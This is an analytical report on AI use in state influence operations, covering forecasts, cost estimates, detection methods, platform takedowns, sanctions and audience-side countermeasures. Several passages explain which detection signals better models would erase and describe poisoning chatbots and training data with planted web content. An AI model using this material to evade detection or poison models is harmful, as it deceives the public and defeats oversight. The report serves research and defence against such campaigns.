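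*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined all 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections collected by the magazine *WIRED*. In 39 of them, nobody was trying to deceive. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the other 39 would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI. In the best-known American case, a fake recording of Joe Biden's voice told voters in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. It took 20 minutes and $1 to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, but a human impersonator could have recorded it almost as easily.

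This is good evidence against the warnings about deepfakes but weaker evidence about covert campaigns. The collection contains only cases that somebody noticed, so it would miss a persona that passed for a real person. Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated the cost of each item separately. The French agency's network published nearly 9,000 articles in about 20 languages, and writing those by hand would have cost far more than a few hundred dollars.

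### Four levels of capability

The effect of more capable models on a campaign depends on how much of the work the operator hands over to them. The probabilities in the table are rough judgements from the evidence so far. They mostly concern what investigators will expose, because people can check that later, though exposure may come years after a campaign begins.

| What the model does | Limit it removes | Limit that remains | Observable sign | Forecast |
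|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people write | Few staff write well in the target language | Readers who trust the account | Foreign-sounding errors disappear | Already routine; 75% that the EEAS finds AI in over half of the incidents it records for 2027 |
| Runs a standing pipeline | Editors must supervise each item | An audience, and knowledge of what it believes | Sites publish day and night in many languages | Already seen; 90% that investigators expose at least five more state-linked pipelines by the end of 2027 |
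| Runs personas and adjusts to the audience | One person can keep up only a few conversations | Platform checks, and strangers' willingness to talk | Accounts change their arguments after replies and hold private conversations for months | 65% that investigators expose a state-linked system with at least 100 such personas by the end of 2028 |
| Manages a campaign for months | Managers must plan, assign work and revise tactics | Reliable evidence of what changed minds, and work done offline | Logs show an agent dropping a theme and reassigning personas without instructions | 25% that investigators expose a state-linked case by the end of 2028; 50% that a state has tried it by then |

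Models already write well enough for most campaigns in major languages, so better ones will help most in languages where current models are still weak. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the shortage of text in many African languages also weakens automated moderation and detection, so poor models don't necessarily protect speakers of those languages. Better writing would still directly reach only a minority of people in Africa. By one estimate, 36% of them were online in 2025, compared with 74% of people worldwide, and radio remained the most widely used news source across 38 countries surveyed. Online claims can reach people who are offline through journalists, officials and religious leaders.

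A pipeline produces more material with less supervision, but an agent running personas could also do what staff don't have time for. It could post about daily life from hundreds of accounts, answer every reply and wait a year before mentioning politics. That would ease the trade-off between staying hidden and reaching people. But the platform would still see phone numbers, devices and login records, which better writing doesn't change. This is why the figure in the table is 65%, although models already argue well enough to do the job.

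An operator can also use real people's accounts instead of building fake ones. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this "cyborg propaganda". A coordinator sends out an instruction, a model turns it into a different message for each volunteer in that person's style, and the volunteers post the results. The accounts are genuine, so checks for fake ones will find nothing. One commercial product of this kind, LogiVote, has domestic political campaigners as clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The paper's description of what such tools can do is based partly on sellers' marketing. A foreign state could buy a similar service through a front, but every volunteer would then be a potential witness.

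An agent that manages a campaign for months would need to know whether its plan was working, and it could find out by paying for opinion polls. If each respondent cost $2.39, the cost per conversation of Chen and colleagues' paid survey panel, a poll of 10,000 people would cost about $24,000. That is around 3% of what "the Company", the St Petersburg network, spent in a month. The operator could run the campaign in some towns and not in others, then compare the poll results. A poll of that size would miss an effect of half a percentage point but would detect a much larger one.

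Contractors have little reason to commission a poll that might show their work had failed. This is a bigger obstacle than the price of polling, and better models won't change it. A sponsor would have to want an honest answer and pay someone other than the contractor to get it.

### What cheaper labour buys

Suppose a campaign spends 30% of its budget on writing, 40% on running accounts and 30% on everything else, such as influencers, web hosting and management. These shares are only illustrative, because no state has published its own. If AI cuts the cost of writing by 90% and of running accounts by 80%, the remaining cost is

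0.30 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.41, or 41% of the original.

The same budget would buy about 2.4 times as much (1 ÷ 0.41). If writing and accounts became free, the remaining 30% of the campaign's costs would still limit the budget to buying at most 3.3 times as much.

The assumed 90% saving on writing is generous if people still check the text. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used reported wages and quotas at Russian troll farms to estimate that a human-written post cost about 44 cents. If someone reviews posts five times as fast as they can write them, and half of the model's posts are usable, a usable post costs

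(44 ÷ 5 + 1) ÷ 0.5 = 19.6 cents,

where the 1 is the cost in cents of running the model. That is a saving of about 55%. Musser found that even a highly reliable model would save at most about 70% while people reviewed its work. A standing pipeline that publishes without review would save more, but mistakes would get through.

AI may save less on real campaign budgets. The Company often spent over $300,000 of its $730,000 monthly budget on placing articles in outlets that already had readers. If AI cut its other costs by 90%, the same budget would buy only about 2.1 times as much.

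Extra volume gains a campaign little when readers' attention is scarce. Respondents in the 2016 Twitter study received an average of about 145 political posts a day, of which about 4 were Russian. At 2.4 times the Russian volume, they would have received about 10 in 151, and most of the extra posts would probably have gone to the strong Republicans who were already the main audience.

An operator could instead keep its output the same and spend the savings on distribution. In the example, writing and accounts would then cost 11% of the old budget, leaving 89% for everything else instead of 30%, or about three times as much for influencers and article placement. This is probably the more dangerous use of the money, because past campaigns lacked access to audiences that others had already built. It would also create more payment records and involve more people who could expose the campaign.

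### How aims would shift

If attention is the main limit, sponsors will probably favour aims that don't depend on winning a large audience. Four such aims already appear in leaked plans or exposed campaigns.

Planting content for search engines and AI chatbots to pick up is the tactic most likely to grow (85% by the end of 2028). Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that about half of American adults now use chatbots, and that many mainstream publishers block AI companies from collecting their articles. In tests by the research laboratory CASM Technology, chatbots cited falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. Such rates depend heavily on the questions asked, as they did in the audits of the Pravda network.

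Planted text could also affect future models. Kunst and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing as little as 0.001% of a medical model's training data with misinformation made its answers measurably more harmful. Nobody has shown that an outsider can do the same to a commercial model's political answers.

Harassment of critics should also increase (80% likely), because it only has to affect the victim. In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues describe thousands of personas that adapt their abuse to the target's responses. The target may leave public life before anyone can distinguish the campaign from genuine criticism. Chinese operators already do much of this by hand, and AI agents would let them harass many more people at once.

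Faked authority has recently produced better results than fake crowds. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rated Dark Clark, a Russian operation, in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, the first operation it has disrupted at that level. The operators ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America, and an invented woman named "Mia Clark" appears to have been their cover. They hired people in the region who seem not to have known who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that these employees, rather than a model, appear to have produced much of the published research. ChatGPT helped create fake leaked documents. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes an Iranian operation that placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names.

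More states will probably try running fake research institutes (80%). A model can give an institute a website, a research programme and prompt replies to email. The operator would still need a few real people, since an institute that never sends anyone to a conference will eventually look odd.

The forecast for staged events is the least certain (60%). A model can help plan and publicise an attack like the one on the Paris mosques, but it can't carry one out. However, good fake video may make staged events more valuable to sponsors, because if journalists learn to distrust footage, they can still go and see a physical event.

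Persuasion won't disappear, but states will probably save it for referendums, elections with little-known candidates and small groups such as journalists or organisers.

### Fewer leakers, more records

An operator that replaces 100 hired commentators with agents has 100 fewer people who might talk to a reporter. It also avoids many of the errors that exposed earlier campaigns, such as misspelled names and Russian turns of phrase.

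However, agents leave more records. An agent that works for months needs a memory of its past results as well as the standing instructions that operators already write, and a copy of that memory would reveal more than the instructions do. An operator can keep the memory from AI companies by running an open-weight model privately, but the operator still has to rent servers and buy phone numbers and web addresses, and those suppliers also keep records.

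Personas that share a model may share habits, as the simulated Telegram channels did. Better models should make personas more varied, so investigators can't count on these shared habits lasting.

Careless operators will therefore probably get caught sooner, and careful ones later or never (75%). The public record would then be an even worse guide to the most capable campaigns.

### How states would differ

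Russia is the most likely to use every level at once, because competing contractors run its campaigns and its officials tolerate exposure. Before the 2026 midterms, American intelligence concluded that the Kremlin had authorised a new digital campaign, according to NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026). Operation Overload released apparently AI-generated videos, some imitating CNN and the BBC, that attacked Democratic candidates for the Senate. American officials still judged the campaign less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier ones, so cheaper tools don't automatically produce a bigger effort. Russia's contractors will probably add AI agents to increase volume, and its intelligence services will probably spend more on front institutions and staged events.

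China has the strongest reasons to build large persona systems on its own machines. It has capable open-weight models, a large domestic industry that sells monitoring and commenting services, and police units assigned to pursue critics abroad. Drozdiak reports that Chinese campaigns before the midterms targeted races relevant to US-China policy, while NV reports that they were less visible than Russia's or Iran's. Taiwan and Chinese dissidents abroad are likelier targets for a long-running system than American voters in general. If Chinese operators stop using ChatGPT for their paperwork, outsiders will lose one of their best sources of information about those operators.

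Iran's plans have exceeded its reach, and its propaganda offices lack staff who write well in foreign languages. Models help with the writing immediately. Iranian operators will probably keep pitching articles to small news sites and posting comments in bulk. They may also keep using American models because they write well, despite the risk of getting caught. Drozdiak reports that their midterm material tried to undermine faith in the whole electoral system. That approach requires less knowledge of particular races.

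Smaller states should account for most of the growth in the number of sponsors (75%), because they can now buy a finished service. Musser found that even states running many large operations a year were unlikely to save money by training their own model, so smaller states will rent general-purpose models or hire firms that rent them. They may target diplomats and investigators more often than foreign voters, as the UAE-linked network did.

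Many states will also target their own citizens. Schroeder and colleagues think the most immediate risk in African conflicts may come from domestic governments and their challengers. They cite a report on an AI-assisted pro-government network in Rwanda, and note that Uganda blocked Facebook in 2021 after the company suspended government-linked accounts. The power to block a platform gives a government an advantage that foreign operators lack.

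Democracies could buy the same tools. Facebook easily spotted the US military's campaign in the Philippines, and a defence ministry with better personas might be tempted to try again.

### The dispute over how much AI changes

Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, the Vanderbilt researchers who published the GoLaxy files, expect propaganda to break with the past. Benson argues that cost, scale and human labour used to limit it. "The GoLaxy discovery showed those limits no longer apply," he says in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action*. Goldstein adds that propagandists can now tailor messages to individuals.

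The GoLaxy files only weakly support this, since they also describe a company short of money and struggling to build accounts. A better argument combines findings from elsewhere. Models outargue trained debaters, mostly by giving more facts faster. One operator could run hundreds of models, and a persona could spend years earning trust. Nobody has run a campaign with all three advantages, so the poor results of the Internet Research Agency's staff may tell us little about how well one would work.

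Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) reply in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits the spread of misinformation more than supply does. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet most people read very few, and those who read many usually go looking for them. More stories won't create more attention. For better stories to give misinformation the upper hand, AI would have to increase their appeal 20 to 100 times more than it increases the appeal of reliable news. They argue that the cost of reaching people remains the bottleneck.

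In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay revisited the question after the 2024 elections, citing an experiment that showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months, with minimal effect. Kapoor and Narayanan add that false stories mostly persuade people who already agree with them, and these people don't need high-quality fakes. Daepp and colleagues also found in interviews that the social setting helps determine whether material resonates or reaches anyone.

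The sceptics' evidence is strong on mass persuasion in rich democracies, though Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that they have less data on other countries. It is weaker on chatbots that build relationships and on attacks against specific targets. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the idea of chatbots that form relationships with people before feeding them misinformation as "entirely speculative", but Anthropic has since caught operators using an agent to talk with a real activist's contacts. And people's limited demand for false stories doesn't protect a dissident from harassment, a diplomat from a fake witness or a chatbot from a planted web page.

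The two sides are partly describing different limits. An operator needs a large audience to change a national vote, and better models do little to provide one. Harassing 500 critics or running a convincing fake institute mostly takes labour, so the case for a break with the past is stronger there. There is perhaps a 5% chance that a credible study will show, by the end of 2028, that an AI-run foreign campaign moved a national vote by at least one point. Researchers would struggle to detect a smaller effect, so an absence of findings won't prove the sceptics right.

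A better test would be how strangers respond to fake personas that keep up long conversations. If investigators expose networks of hundreds of agent-run accounts and find that nearly all the replies came from other accounts in the same network, the sceptics will have been right about these campaigns too. If many real people talked with the accounts for months, past campaigns will be a poor guide to future ones.

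## Evidence on measures against the operators

An influence operation needs accounts, software, money, web addresses and people, and defenders can target each of these. Platforms remove accounts and AI companies ban users. Governments freeze assets, seize websites, prosecute people and occasionally attack an operator's computers. These measures mostly slow operators down, because operators tend to live in countries that won't arrest them and can cheaply replace most of what they lose. All of these measures also require someone to find the operation first.

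### How investigators find a campaign

Many investigations start with suspicious text. Language models tend to pick likely words, so software can estimate whether a model wrote a text by measuring how predictable it is. Editing the text makes the estimate less reliable. Developers can also build a hidden statistical mark into a model's output, but an operator who runs an open-weight model privately can avoid it.

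*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) investigates how Storm-1516 produced 2,646 French articles on 84 fake news sites. A language model searched the articles for notes left in by the model that wrote them, and found some on 50 of the sites. In 81 articles, the notes gave the writing model an identity, such as an expert with 30 years' experience. Another type of note, found in 115 articles, commented on the writing task, and 42 articles contained stray English text. One article included a ten-point checklist, generated by the writing model, of instructions marked as completed, such as condemning Macron and Zelensky, describing Putin positively and removing references to other media. The counts are approximate because nobody checked the search against human judgements. Over 90% of the articles contained no such note.

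The researchers then tested which model had done the writing. A model asked to rewrite a text usually changes it less if a similar model wrote it. Seven models rewrote the propaganda and a comparison set of 2,385 newspaper articles, and the researchers scored each rewrite as

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn the original into the rewrite ÷ length of the longer text).

Recorded Future had already suspected three models from Meta's Llama 3 family. All three changed the propaganda less than the newspaper articles, as the theory predicts. But so did two models related to Mistral, one of which showed the largest difference, so the test supports the Llama 3 theory without ruling out Mistral. Part of the difference may also come from other differences between propaganda and newspaper articles. The method can only rank the models that the researchers include, and each one took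 about 95 hours of computing on a specialised chip.

Both model families include open-weight models, so if Storm-1516 ran one privately, no AI company could have stopped it by banning its accounts.

AI-written text alone isn't evidence of a covert operation, since millions of honest people use chatbots to write. Investigators therefore look for accounts that behave alike. They count how often each pair of accounts posts the same link, image or sentence within a short time, and compare the result with the rate among ordinary users. Genuine supporters of a cause also post alike, so mistakes are common. If 10,000 of a platform's 10 million accounts were fake, software that caught 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine accounts would flag 9,000 fake accounts and 99,900 genuine ones. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

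Technical records give firmer evidence. Baker and Bengani could connect the Social Design Agency's websites because nearly all of them had used the same internet address. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account that was linked to Chinese hackers and registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send messages designed to steal passwords.

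Better models would erase some of these signals and leave others untouched.

| Signal | Example | Likely effect of better models |
|---|---|---|
| Language errors | The "Svetofor coalition" on the Burke Institute's site | Mostly disappears |
| Leftover instructions | The ten-point checklist | Mostly disappears |
| Copied text | DC Weekly's early articles | Mostly disappears |
| Shared style across accounts | Simulated Telegram channels | Weakens |
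| Accounts that mainly boost each other | Spamouflage | Remains unless real people start to respond |
| Shared servers, phone numbers or email addresses | The agency's websites | Little change |
| Payments | Tenet Media | Little change |
| Leaks and witnesses | The Social Design Agency's files | Fewer witnesses, more records |

Outsiders who can only read posts will lose most of their evidence, but platforms, hosting companies and banks will keep theirs, so cooperation among these companies will matter more.

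### Takedowns by platforms

In a takedown, the operator loses whatever the account had built up. That loss is small for a throwaway account and much larger for a persona with years of history and real followers. Agents would make such personas cheaper to build, but the operator would still lose the time spent building them.

The best-documented example is Meta's long effort to remove Doppelganger. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025), a report by CheckFirst and two other groups that monitor online platforms, compares the Social Design Agency's leaked files with the adverts it ran on Facebook. Meta first described the operation in September 2022 and kept removing its accounts. In minutes from June 2024, the agency's staff recorded that political advertising had become impossible in Germany, though they still saw "loopholes" in France, Italy and Poland. They discussed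 dropping links and mixing politics with harmless material, such as cats.

An operator that has to hide its message among cat pictures has lost some of its power to persuade. But Meta had been removing Doppelganger's accounts for almost two years by then, and the operation apparently left Meta's platforms only in 2025. Platforms evidently have to keep removing accounts to hinder an operation, and it can carry on wherever it meets less resistance, as Doppelganger did on X.

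### Bans by AI companies

OpenAI first reported disrupting the Russian operation it calls "Stop News" in October 2024. A year later, it reported that the operators had returned to ChatGPT after being banned and were running websites posing as the same African and British news outlets as before. The operation looked like the work of a marketing company, which also wrote adverts for unlicensed online gambling.

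The operators had changed their methods. They asked ChatGPT for far fewer images and instead asked for French video scripts and scene descriptions, apparently to paste into another company's video model. Some of the videos showed an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, also found that the number of AI images in the operation had fallen sharply after Meta and OpenAI published reports on it.

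The new material didn't reach many people. The main X account had 172 followers, and the YouTube channel's 50 videos averaged about 5,100 views, with no sign that anyone shared them. OpenAI also cut the operation's Breakout Scale rating from Three to Two, but not because of the ban. The original rating relied on apparent partnerships with British websites, which VIGINUM and other researchers found were probably fictional. The operators seem to have used technical flaws to add material to the sites without their owners' knowledge.

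In another case, a Chinese network kept posting on X after OpenAI banned its ChatGPT accounts. The Philippine news site Philstar independently discovered part of the network.

Banning an operator is easy for the company, but the company can then no longer see what the operator does, and the operator may move to a private open-weight model. A company that waits before banning learns more, but its model goes on helping the campaign. OpenAI says that many requests, such as translating a text, could come from an honest user or an operator, so it judges patterns of behaviour rather than single requests. The findings a company publishes are probably more useful than the ban, because platforms and researchers can use them to find the rest of the network.

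### Sanctions and domain seizures

Sanctions freeze a target's assets and forbid companies to do business with it. The EU sanctioned the Social Design Agency in July 2023, the United States in March 2024 and Britain in October 2024. Facebook carried the agency's adverts for most of that period.

Bouchaud and colleagues could link particular adverts to the agency because the leaked files included 452 cartoons with their creation dates. They matched 76 of these cartoons to 360 Facebook adverts. On 3 April 2024, two weeks after the American sanctions, Facebook showed French users two adverts with cartoons that the agency's artists had drawn the day before.

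The researchers estimate that after the EU sanctions the adverts drew over 123,000 clicks and earned Meta about $338,000, though their detailed calculation gives about 192,000 clicks and $331,000. Both estimates use click rates and prices from the agency's 2022 records, and by 2024 the agency was trying adverts without links, so the number of clicks is uncertain. The evidence that the adverts continued is much stronger. Estimated monthly spending on the adverts they detected rose from about $26,000 in late 2023 to $32,000 between April and July 2024, so the American sanctions had no visible effect on it.

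The sanctions failed here because Meta didn't know who it was dealing with. EU law requires platforms to show who paid for an advert, but Meta relied on what advertisers declared, and some of them gave their name as "Fake" or a single full stop. Checking payers' identities would make sanctions more useful, but it would create extra work for every small business that advertises. Operators would probably respond by renting accounts from real people or paying influencers.

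Seizing web addresses is quicker. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 addresses that Doppelganger had used, which broke existing links to those sites. New addresses cost a few dollars each, and the campaign carried on. The FBI affidavit behind the seizure, which named Kremlin officials, probably did the campaign more damage than the seizure itself.

### Indictments

An indictment can stop people within a country's reach. Tenet Media closed within days of the charges in September 2024, although prosecutors had charged only the two RT employees, who remained out of reach. If RT had run its own fake accounts from Moscow, there would have been no American company to shut down. Operators are therefore more exposed to the law when they use someone else's audience than when they build their own.

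A trial can also harm the prosecution more than the defendant. Concord Management, one of Prigozhin's companies, used American lawyers to contest the 2018 indictment over the Internet Research Agency (IRA). Contesting the charges gave the company a right to see some of the government's evidence. Prosecutors dropped the charges against it in March 2020, partly to protect sensitive information. The indictment was still one of the most detailed public accounts of how the IRA worked.

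### Public attribution

Naming the sponsor of an operation lets platforms and other governments act, and can embarrass the sponsor. Exposure worked on Gorbachev partly because he wanted something from Washington. The Social Design Agency's managers, however, welcomed attention. They counted how many posts by fact-checkers in four countries concerned the agency's material over nine months, and concluded that the campaign was succeeding in France and Germany. They recommended concentrating next on Italy and Spain.

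Investigators can make exposure less useful to contractors by publishing how few people saw the material. From the Bavarian server data, for example, a Kremlin official could learn that a campaign got about 104 clicks, which the contractor had no reason to report. This won't deter a sponsor that wants only to appear powerful, and publishing technical evidence can help operators avoid repeating their mistakes.

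### Cyber operations

On the day of the 2018 midterm elections, US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, cut off the IRA's internet access, according to officials quoted by the *Washington Post* in February 2019. A Russian news agency linked to the IRA acknowledged an attack on its servers but called it a failure.

Even if the attack worked as intended, it probably changed few votes. Russian posts were a small part of what American Twitter users received in 2016, and silencing the IRA for one day would remove only a few of them. The attack may have helped more by preventing false stories about the vote count, or by making the staff feel watched, but there is no public evidence of either. It didn't end the operation, and by 2020 people linked to the IRA were running a fake left-wing news site called Peace Data.

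Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, later ran such work through a joint Election Security Group. Lyngaas reports in *US cyber team hasn't been activated yet to protect midterm elections* that the group targeted Iranian hackers in 2020 and Russian propaganda companies in 2024. A former member called it his most impactful work at the command but said that the details often had to stay secret, so outsiders can't check his claim. Attacking an operator also risks retaliation and may reveal how the attackers got in. A campaign run by AI agents on rented servers in several countries would be harder to take offline than an office in St Petersburg.

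### How tips connect the evidence

Organisations can fill some of the gaps in what each can see by sharing information. Peace Data came to light because the FBI told Facebook about it, and Facebook then found the accounts promoting the site. OpenAI connected its own cases with Anthropic's only after Anthropic published its findings. Meta deletes adverts from its public library after a year, so Bouchaud and colleagues could study the Doppelganger adverts only because two research groups had kept copies. Icard and colleagues built their collection from fake sites that VIGINUM and Recorded Future had listed.

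Unlike companies and researchers, governments can provide intelligence about what a foreign state has ordered. A platform that knows an operation is coming can search for it before it has followers.

### What the United States cut

From 2025 the Trump administration closed or reduced most of the American offices that supplied this intelligence. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) lists the main losses, and OPB's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026) reports that the federal government also stopped funding the states' own threat-sharing centre.

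| Body | Work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigated operations and warned officials and platforms | Closed in early 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinated the intelligence agencies' work | Cut back in 2025, with its duties split among other offices |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helped states protect elections | Lost about a third of its staff |
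| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Tracked foreign propaganda abroad | Closed |
| States' election threat-sharing centre | Gave election offices security tools and advice | Lost federal funding in 2025 |

The government kept some of this capacity. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reports that two officials took over coordinating intelligence on the 2026 elections, and that the Election Security Group, still inactive in April, was expected to return. But in March, for the first time since the 2016 vote, the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment left out foreign threats to elections.

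States hired private firms to replace most of the election security services they had lost. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, told NOTUS that intelligence briefings were the exception, "not something that we can just go to a store and buy" (*States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*).

Federal contact with state officials and Congress improved somewhat before the vote on 3 November 2026. In August, 85 days before the election, CISA held one of its first broad calls with state officials, according to PBS. In October, two senior Democrats in Congress reported better access to intelligence under Jay Clayton, the new intelligence chief (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*). They had received a classified assessment that Russia was trying to harm their party but no country was trying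 to hack into voting systems (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*).

Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026) reports that two days before the vote, CNN still described the channels for passing such warnings to election officials as the weakest since 2016. On election day in 2024, CISA ran a war room and briefed reporters every few hours. The *New York Times* expected it to be largely absent from the 2026 midterms, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

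Nobody has shown that the cuts changed any result. Private researchers still exposed the fake Talarico videos, so the loss was probably small for campaigns that anyone can see on X. The loss was greater for hidden campaigns, where intelligence may be the only early warning. A government that searches less will detect fewer campaigns, so an election with few detected campaigns is weak evidence that the offices were unnecessary.

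### France and the European Union

France set up VIGINUM in 2021 within the secretariat that advises the prime minister on defence and national security. It looks for campaigns that combine misleading claims, artificial or automated spreading, foreign involvement and a threat to the nation's fundamental interests. It studies public material and can't order anyone to remove a post. The government decides whether to accuse another state.

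In the EU, the EEAS collects and analyses incidents, member states must agree unanimously on sanctions, and the European Commission can fine large platforms that don't deal with serious risks. The EU therefore has far more power over platforms than VIGINUM does, but its response can stall at more points, as happened with the Social Design Agency's adverts.

VIGINUM's advantage is detailed technical reporting that others can reuse. VIGINUM, the EEAS and the British Foreign Office jointly published the evidence that helped correct OpenAI's rating of Stop News. A small country without such an agency would gain more from joint reporting like this than from its own sanctions list.

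### The risk of policing lawful speech

Republicans defended cutting the Foreign Malign Influence Center by arguing that its work suppressed conservatives' speech, The Record reports. A Homeland Security spokesperson told ProPublica that CISA had been "electioneering instead of defending America's critical infrastructure".

The objection has some basis. Before the 2020 election, CISA forwarded complaints about false posts to platforms, including posts by Americans. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to government contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it never decided whether the contacts were lawful. In Europe, the EEAS mistakenly listed three Dutch media outlets in its public disinformation database, and withdrew the entries in 2018 after the outlets went to court.

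Foreign operators make such mistakes more likely by repeating opinions that citizens already hold. An office investigating Chinese accounts that complain about data centres will also find many Americans with the same complaint. As better models remove foreign-sounding errors and copied text, investigators may be tempted to treat the opinion itself as a clue. They would then flag mostly innocent people, as in the example of the 10 million accounts.

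Closing the offices would remove this danger, but also the intelligence that only they can supply. Tighter rules on their work would keep most of the benefit. VIGINUM already has an ethics and science committee that oversees its work, and the Active Measures Working Group limited itself to falsehoods it could prove from unclassified evidence. Critics of government pressure on platforms have proposed that officials publish every request they make about users' posts. A stricter rule would bar officials from asking platforms to remove citizens' lawful posts, but let them pass on technical evidence such as server addresses and payment records. Anyone wrongly named as part of a foreign operation should have a quick way to get a public correction. These rules would let some foreign posts stay online, mostly ones that few people were reading.

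## Evidence on measures that protect audiences and information sources

Some defences help people judge what they read or give them better sources, so they work even if nobody finds the operator. Most of them leave lawful posts online. Their measured effects are usually small, and researchers have rarely tested them against a state campaign.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024), by Jon Bateman and Dean Jackson, reviewed ten measures and found none that was well studied, very effective and easy to scale. Fact-checking was the most studied. Bateman and Jackson recommend combining measures that already have good evidence with slower investments in media literacy and local journalism. They also warn that nobody can judge a countermeasure without knowing how much harm disinformation does.

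*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a large experiment with consenting users during the 2020 American election. For three months, the platforms showed these users about 70% less content from sources that repeatedly published falsehoods. None of the measured attitudes or beliefs changed, even among people who had seen the most of this content.

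The experiment changed most people's feeds only slightly. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) reports that Facebook users lost about three of the 250 posts they saw each day. Meta counted a source as untrustworthy only after its fact-checkers had caught it twice, and state operators rotate accounts to stay below such thresholds. The experiment is good evidence that hiding known untrustworthy sources does little to change most people's beliefs over three months, but weak evidence about the effect of hiding covert accounts.

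### Warnings about manipulation techniques

*Prebunking* shows people a mild example of a manipulation technique, such as scaremongering, so that they recognise it later. Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues ran a 19-second prebunking video as an Instagram advert in a campaign aimed at 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 (*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, 2026). They then asked some users which technique a made-up headline used. About 60% of those who had seen the video answered correctly, compared with 38% of a control group. Five months later the gap was still 22 points. Showing the video a thousand times cost $8.25, so 10 million showings would cost about $82,500.

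The 806 people who answered the first poll may not be typical. The treatment group contained only people who had watched at least half the video, and Instagram's software chose whom to show it to. The researchers got 403 answers from 45,285 people in the treatment group but had to target 188,137 in the control group to get the same number, so the treated users were probably already more attentive. People who recognise scaremongering may also still believe the claim. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behavior* describes a separate experiment that targeted 967,640 users of X with either a prebunking video or a control video and found no meaningful change in what people posted or shared. X's imprecise advert targeting probably made any effect harder to detect.

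*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such lessons help people tell true claims from false ones. The researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to five groups. One group read a briefing on 13 kinds of persuasion common in false claims, with a reminder that persuasive wording doesn't make a claim false. Everyone then rated 20 claims from 1 to 7, and the researchers measured the gap between each person's average ratings of true and false claims.

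The briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points, which could be due to chance. The effect was 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics and only 0.04 on familiar ones. This is encouraging, because state operators often choose subjects their audience knows little about. But the estimate for unfamiliar topics is imprecise (the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.80). Also, only 85% of people in the groups that studied persuasion techniques finished the experiment, compared with 92% in the other groups, so those who finished may have been more motivated.

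Teaching people to spot manipulation techniques also offers little protection against true but selectively chosen facts. In the persuasion experiments, models persuaded people mainly by supplying many facts, and a persona can do this without scaremongering or inventing a conspiracy.

### Media-literacy lessons

In the strongest trial of media-literacy teaching, *Countering Misinformation Early*, Amar and colleagues recruited about 13,500 students in 583 villages in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. They randomly chose half the villages for four classes on health misinformation. Students in the other villages learned conversational English, so that both groups put in similar effort.

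In the weeks after the last class, the students who had studied misinformation were better at telling true stories from false ones by 0.32 standard deviations, about three times the effect of an earlier, shorter programme in India. They were also more careful about what they would share, by 0.21 standard deviations. Six of the eight test stories were new to them, so they had learned a skill and weren't just remembering answers. About four months later, the benefit remained, extended to political claims, and had partly spread to the students' parents.

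The programme needed 50 trained teachers, a state agency to recruit families and several months of classes. It might work less well on adults who already distrust the teacher or the government. Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024) reviewed nine trials in poorer countries and found that such teaching worked in some cases but not all. A government that starts just before an election campaign will not have time to teach a whole population this way.

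### Fact-checks and crowd-written notes

Bateman and Jackson found that fact-checks correct beliefs about specific claims and rarely backfire, but don't necessarily change how people feel about a politician or policy. AI can also deliver corrections in conversation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations lowered belief in false claims but left people no better at judging new ones later.

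X and Meta rely on notes that users write. X's system, Community Notes, shows a note under a post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta adopted a similar system when it ended professional fact-checking in the United States in April 2025.

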